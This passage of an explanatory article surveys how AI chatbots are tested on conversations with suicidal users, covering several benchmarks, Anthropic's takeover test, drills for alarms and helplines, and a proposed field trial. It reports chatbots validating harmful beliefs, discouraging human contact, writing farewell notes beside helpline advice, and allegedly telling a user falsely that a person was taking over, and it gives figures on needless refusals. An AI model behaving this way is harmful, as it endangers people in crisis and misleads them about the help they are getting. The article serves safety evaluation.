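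*DistressBench*, which the data company Scale AI released in October 2026, has 718 conversations. In 299 of them the user sends one message, and in nearly all the others three. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages and set criteria for a good reply to each conversation, 6,901 in all. A language model drafted most of the criteria, but the clinicians reworded 88.5% of the drafts and added 1,731 of their own. Each criterion has a weight, and three language models vote on whether the final reply meets it:

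score = weights of the criteria met / weights of all the criteria

Suppose the student's conversation had three criteria: asking about suicide (weight 15), naming a crisis line (10) and not moralising (5). A reply that did everything except name a crisis line would score 20 out of 30, or 67%.

Of the 25 models tested, the best, Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4% and the median model 71.4%. The clinicians' own model answers scored 98.7%, although they had the criteria in front of them. The averages conceal large differences between kinds of criteria:

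| What the criteria cover | Median model | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Not moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoiding harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognising the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Giving resources the person can act on | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalation | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Safety disclaimers | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The median for disclaimers is low partly because the drafting software put a disclaimer criterion in every conversation. The de-escalation figure is more worrying, because the typical model avoids saying anything harmful but does less than half of what clinicians wanted it to do to calm the situation.

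Even when a model had met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one resource action in 35.3% of conversations. The researchers examined 200 of these conversations and found that the model offered some route to human help in 94.5% of them, and did so in the final reply in 82%. Most of the failures were vague or incomplete guidance rather than a complete lack of it. Still, the model offered no route at all in 5.5% of the conversations, and "reach out to someone you trust" is not much use to a student who can't think of anyone.

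The replies also barely improved as the danger grew. Models averaged 70.0% when the user was planning self-harm and 71.9% when the user was already acting. A system meant to respond more urgently at each step would need to do much better.

The scoring also favours long replies because they have more chances to meet a criterion, even though the student might not read a long reply at two in the morning. The leading model's median reply was 747 words, compared with 320 for the models as a group, and adjusting for length moved it from first place to seventh.

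The researchers also tested whether models were unable to write the missing parts or just did not favour them. They showed 22 models their own failed replies beside replies that met the criterion. For 85% of the lost credit, the model did not initially prefer the reply that met the criterion, but could identify it once told the criterion. This doesn't explain why the model left the material out, but it suggests that many of the gaps come from different ideas of a good reply, which a company can address with clearer instructions.

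### Users who answer back

In *DistressBench*, the user's next message is the same whatever the model writes, whereas a real student might calm down, get angry or leave.

Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, have a language model play the user instead. The team, most of them at the mental health company Spring Health, created 100 characters: 30 each at high, medium and low risk of suicide, and ten at no risk. They recommend two conversations per character, each up to 30 turns long. A second model then works through as many as 35 questions, most of them yes or no, about five things:

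- whether the chatbot noticed the possible risk
- whether it asked about it
- whether it guided the person to human care
- whether it was supportive
- whether it respected the limits of an AI

Each answer determines the next question, so developers can see which fault lowered the score. The ten characters at no risk help detect false alarms, which count as "suboptimal" rather than harmful.

The simulated users can also leave if they find the conversation unhelpful, and many did, apparently out of frustration. Few tests measure how often users leave. Simulated users are only a rough guide to when real people would leave, but if simulated students leave one version of the assistant twice as often as another, someone should read those conversations.

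Belli and colleagues score only the chatbot's text, not banners, timers or handoffs to people. Their test can therefore help assess restricted mode but is of little use for assessing the rest of the system.

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* comes closer to what people actually use. Researchers at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, tested six chatbot products through their public interfaces between May and July 2026. The products included the companion apps Replika and Character.AI, and the researchers tested three different Character.AI characters, which made eight configurations. They called the test MIRROR-Eval. A language model played six people, from a teenager to an elderly widow, at two stages. At the *ideation* stage the person had suicidal thoughts but no plan, and at the *planning* stage they had an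 explicit plan. With ten conversations for each combination:

8 configurations × 6 people × 2 stages × 10 = 960 conversations of 20 turns

A judge model marked nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as validating a harmful belief or discouraging human contact. The researchers classed a conversation as high-intensity harm if it contained at least five marks. The share of conversations in this class was 10.0% for Claude Sonnet 5, 16.7% for GPT-5.5, 35.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 76.7% for Replika and 82.5% for Grok 4.3. The three Character.AI characters ranged from 85.0% to 92.5%, and the one that posed as a therapist had the highest rate.

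GPT-5.5's rate fell from 23.3% at the ideation stage to 10.0% at the planning stage, while Grok's rose from 65% to 100%. A company that tested only explicit plans would have overestimated GPT-5.5's safety with someone like the student, who has not mentioned a plan.

Here too, recognising the danger did not guarantee a safe reply. Grok recognised the crisis in 85% of conversations and still had one of the highest rates of harm. An alarm might therefore do little to make its replies safer, since it usually recognised the crisis without one.

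The judge was GPT-5.4, a close relative of one of the models under test. Anthropic advises against this. Six experts approved the definitions of the harmful behaviours, but their approval doesn't show how accurately the judge applied them. The difference between 10.0% and 16.7% may therefore mean little, but the difference between 10% and 80% is probably too large for the judge's bias to explain.

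### The same model in the app and through the developer interface

Many researchers test models through an API, the interface developers use to build a model into their own software. The consumer app may add hidden instructions, filters and banners, so its users may get different results.

Transluce, a nonprofit in San Francisco that studies AI behaviour, examined this difference in a test published in August 2026. It ran more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users in crisis and 77 model variants, and graded 14 behaviours that it had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Transluce made the simulated users more realistic by using anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people discuss mental health with their chatbots.

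Recent models hardly ever endorsed or facilitated suicide. They reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the relevant conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Apart from the banners, the models were not generally safer in the consumer apps than through the API. In these products, the safety of a reply seems to depend mostly on the model itself.

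The remaining failures closely resemble the student's case. Models still helped with creative writing when the details suggested it was about the user's own suicide, and a few still helped with farewell notes to relatives. "Models aren't great at detecting that, and they'll still help with the task," Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, said in Axios' *Study* (2026). Newer models often urged the user to seek support and supplied the harmful text in the same reply.

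A single overall grade can hide harmful behaviour in a reply, because the supportive parts raise the score. MIRROR-Eval counts harmful behaviour against the chatbot regardless of any protective behaviour that accompanies it. This is the better rule, because a reply that gives a helpline number and then writes the user's goodbye letter should fail.

Filters need testing as well. One of the models in *DistressBench* returned an empty reply in 7.5% of conversations. The rate was 34.2% in conversations where the user's distress was escalating, but only 0.8% in those about planning suicide, so the filter was apparently reacting to agitation rather than danger. *DistressBench* scored an empty reply as zero, but a test that looked only for harmful text would have counted it as a success.

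### Taking over a conversation that has gone wrong

When a monitor fires late, the assistant has to recover from its own mistakes. The closest published test of this comes from Anthropic, and it works by a technique called *prefilling*:

1. Users share real conversations anonymously through Claude's feedback button. Anthropic selects ones that involve mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm, including some that older Claude models handled badly.
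2. It gives the conversation to a newer model as if that model had written all the earlier replies.
3. The newer model continues from there, and Anthropic assesses whether it responds appropriately.

This is difficult because a language model tends to stay consistent with what it appears to have said. Anthropic compares the task to steering a ship that is already moving.

Opus 4.5 scored higher on the takeover test (91%) than on the ordinary multi-turn test (86%), although Anthropic describes the takeover test as harder. Sonnet 4.5 (73%) and Opus 4.1 (36%) scored lower than on the ordinary test, as expected. The two tests use different conversations, so Opus 4.5's higher score may not be meaningful, but it is a reason not to treat 91% as a general recovery rate. People who press a feedback button are also not typical users, and Anthropic ran the test without the system prompt that Claude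 normally receives.

The test also doesn't include an alarm. A company could add one by continuing each troubled conversation in four ways: with no alarm, with a warning alone, with a warning and instructions, and with a switch to another model. Comparing the results would show how much each measure helps. A simulated user should then continue for another 20 turns and ask for the letter again in different words, because one good reply doesn't show that the assistant has recovered.

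Anthropic also tested for needless refusals. Opus 4.5 refused 0.075% of harmless single messages on subjects such as suicide prevention research. But the company gave no separate figure for ambiguous messages, a category that includes fiction and so would cover the novelist's request.

### Drills for the whole system

A model can pass all these tests even if the phone number in the banner doesn't work, so the company also has to rehearse the complete response with every part connected.

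**Forced alarms.** Engineers can trigger the alarm at a chosen turn, such as the second, fifteenth or eightieth, regardless of the monitor's score. They then check that the banner appears, that the instructions reach the assistant, and that the restrictions persist when the simulated student opens a new chat. Some alarms should fire when half the letter is already on the screen. Goel and colleagues did something similar on a small scale by attaching risk labels to single posts. *DistressBench*, MIRROR-Eval and VERA-MH don't force alarms, though companies may do so privately.

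**False alarms on fiction.** The engineers trigger the alarm in the novelist's conversation and count how many messages pass before the assistant is helping with the chapter again. Transluce found models helping with fiction that was really about the user, so each of these conversations needs a second version in which the character has the user's course, flatmate and failed exam. To pass on both versions, the assistant must treat them differently.

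The crisis banner may fail to appear. Moen (2026), in *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, a research summary posted on an app maker's website, cites a published test in which a consumer health chatbot showed its banner in only 4 of 14 scenarios involving suicidal thoughts. Fourteen scenarios are too few to estimate a precise rate, but enough to show that the banner was unreliable.

**Dead numbers.** Staff can call each helpline from the country where the banner lists it, including at night. They arrange the calls with the helpline first so that they don't keep a counsellor from someone in danger. PsyPost's *ai chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide related questions study finds* reports a study by RAND, an American research organisation, in which ChatGPT consistently gave an outdated hotline number instead of 988. Staff need to call because they can't tell from the list whether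 an outdated number still connects or whether anyone answers a current one.

**Absent reviewers.** In this drill, no reviewer accepts the case. The software should try a second reviewer, and the assistant should tell the student that no one has joined yet. Zane Shamblin's family allege that ChatGPT told him a person was taking over when none was, and this drill could catch such a message before a user sees it. The drill is most useful when it is unannounced, takes place at three in the morning on a public holiday, and uses a language that few reviewers speak.

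The company should measure the time from the alarm until a person first contacts the user. Cerebral's figure of 8 to 13 minutes covers only the time until a specialist had read the message, and OpenAI's one-hour goal for Trusted Contact covers only the review. The company should report the slowest 5% of cases along with the median, because the median can be short even if some users wait all night.

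One main measure for each behaviour would make these drills easier to compare:

| Behaviour | Main measure | Closest published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Termination | Share of users at risk whom the system locks out | Tests of when Claude chose to end a chat, which concerned harmful requests rather than suicidal users |
| Scripted fallback | Share of true alarms that put a working local number on the screen | The banner test cited by Moen and the RAND finding in PsyPost |
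| Handoff | Time from the alarm until a person contacts the user | Cerebral's time to triage |
| Restricted mode | Share of conversations with neither harmful help nor withdrawal in the next 20 replies | Anthropic's takeover test and MIRROR-Eval |

The company should publish the false-alarm results beside these. Otherwise it could improve the figure for banners by showing one to everybody.

### Simulated users and model judges

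These tests depend on language models that imitate people in distress. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), clinicians rated the simulated users in an early version of VERA-MH and gave mixed ratings for realism. It isn't obvious what the clinicians should have compared the simulated users with, since clinicians know how people talk in therapy, but people often write to chatbots more bluntly.

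The tests are also tied to particular countries. The characters in VERA-MH are mostly American and write in English. *DistressBench* assumes American crisis services, and MIRROR-Eval is set in Singapore, with characters who may mix languages. A good score on one of these tests may not hold for a student in Lagos or Warsaw.

The evidence on model judges is more encouraging. Bentley and colleagues had six clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians rating each conversation. The clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77, and a model judge's agreement with their consensus was 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues agreed far less, but they rated broad qualities such as empathy, while Bentley's clinicians checked specific items, such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about safety. All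 six of Bentley's clinicians worked for Spring Health, which developed the test, so an outside group might agree less.

It is safer to judge the whole stretch of conversation after an alarm than to ask at which turn the assistant went wrong, because raters may not agree about individual turns. The clinicians who checked *DistressBench* agreed fairly well about final replies, at 0.64. When they labelled the same conversations turn by turn, their agreement was about 0.03, barely better than chance, and the researchers withdrew that part of the analysis.

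Even perfect agreement among clinicians would not show that a reply helped anybody. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes an August 2026 review of 119 papers on the mental health harms of chatbots. The reviewers listed 22 kinds of harm, but found it unclear how often problems such as flattery and false information occur or how they affect users.

The most basic choice, whether to continue the conversation at all, is also unsettled. Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?* compared six models and found that only Claude and Grok 3 consistently invited the user to keep talking. Sentio did not clearly count this for or against them. Continuing might help someone feel supported until a person is available, but stopping and firmly directing them to a crisis service might be more responsible. This cannot be settled by simulation, because the answer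 depends on what people do after the conversation ends.

### A field trial of two responses

A company could find out by randomly assigning consenting users to one of two responses. Closing the chat on half of them would be indefensible, so both responses have to be ones that a reasonable clinician might choose. The following design is a proposal:

1. **Consent in advance.** The company invites adults to join when they are setting up their account, explains both responses, and lets them leave at any time. It does not ask anyone to read a consent form in the middle of a crisis.
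2. **Entry.** When the monitor fires, the assistant asks about suicide. Only people who confirm suicidal thoughts, but report no intent, plan, preparation or injury, enter the trial. The novelist says no and carries on writing.
3. **Assignment.** The software randomly gives each person either a *short referral* or a *bridge conversation*. In the short referral, the assistant responds warmly, urges them to contact someone, and doesn't invite further discussion, though it answers if they write again. In the bridge conversation, it invites them to keep talking, helps them choose a person and practises what they might say. Both groups see the same banner, and the assistant declines to write a farewell letter in either.
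4. **Protection.** Clinicians are on call throughout. Anyone whose risk rises leaves the assigned response and gets urgent help. An independent board reviews the results as they come in and can stop the trial.
5. **Follow-up.** The next day, everyone receives a message asking whether they contacted a friend, a professional or a crisis line, how they feel now, and whether they have hurt themselves.

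The student would not qualify, because asking for a goodbye letter counts as preparation. The results would apply to people one level of risk below the student. This is a limitation, but it is hard to justify experimenting on anyone in greater danger.

The main outcome would be contact with another person within 24 hours. Koko's trial gives an idea of the numbers: on the most cautious count, 16.1% of one group and 20.5% of the other used a crisis service. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 16% and 20%, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is:

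*n* = 7.85 × [0.16 × 0.84 + 0.20 × 0.80] / (0.20 − 0.16)² ≈ 1,440

A large chat company could recruit 2,900 people quickly even if few users agreed to take part. Suicide attempts would be a more important outcome to measure than phone calls, but they are much rarer. If 1% of one group and 0.8% of the other attempted suicide during the follow-up period, the same formula gives about 35,000 people per group. These percentages are invented, but any realistic ones would require a very large trial. It would probably need access to health records as well as people's own reports.

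Companies already change how their assistants respond to suicidal users whenever they release a new model, without a comparison group or an independent board. A trial with consent would expose people to less uncertainty than that and give researchers results to learn from. Some people will still object to any experiment on users who are thinking of suicide, and the criticism of Koko's later research shows how badly one can go without proper consent.

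This test would still have limitations. People who agree in advance may trust the company more than those who refuse. With clinicians on call, both responses may look safer than they would in ordinary use, as may have happened with Therabot. The follow-up message may prompt someone to call a friend, though it would do so in both groups. Fewer than half of Koko's users answered their follow-up message, so the researchers would need to agree beforehand on how to count people who don't reply.

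Outside researchers should register the study plan in advance, hold the data and publish the result whatever it is. A company earns more when people keep talking to its assistant, so it should not be the only judge of whether the longer conversation helped them.
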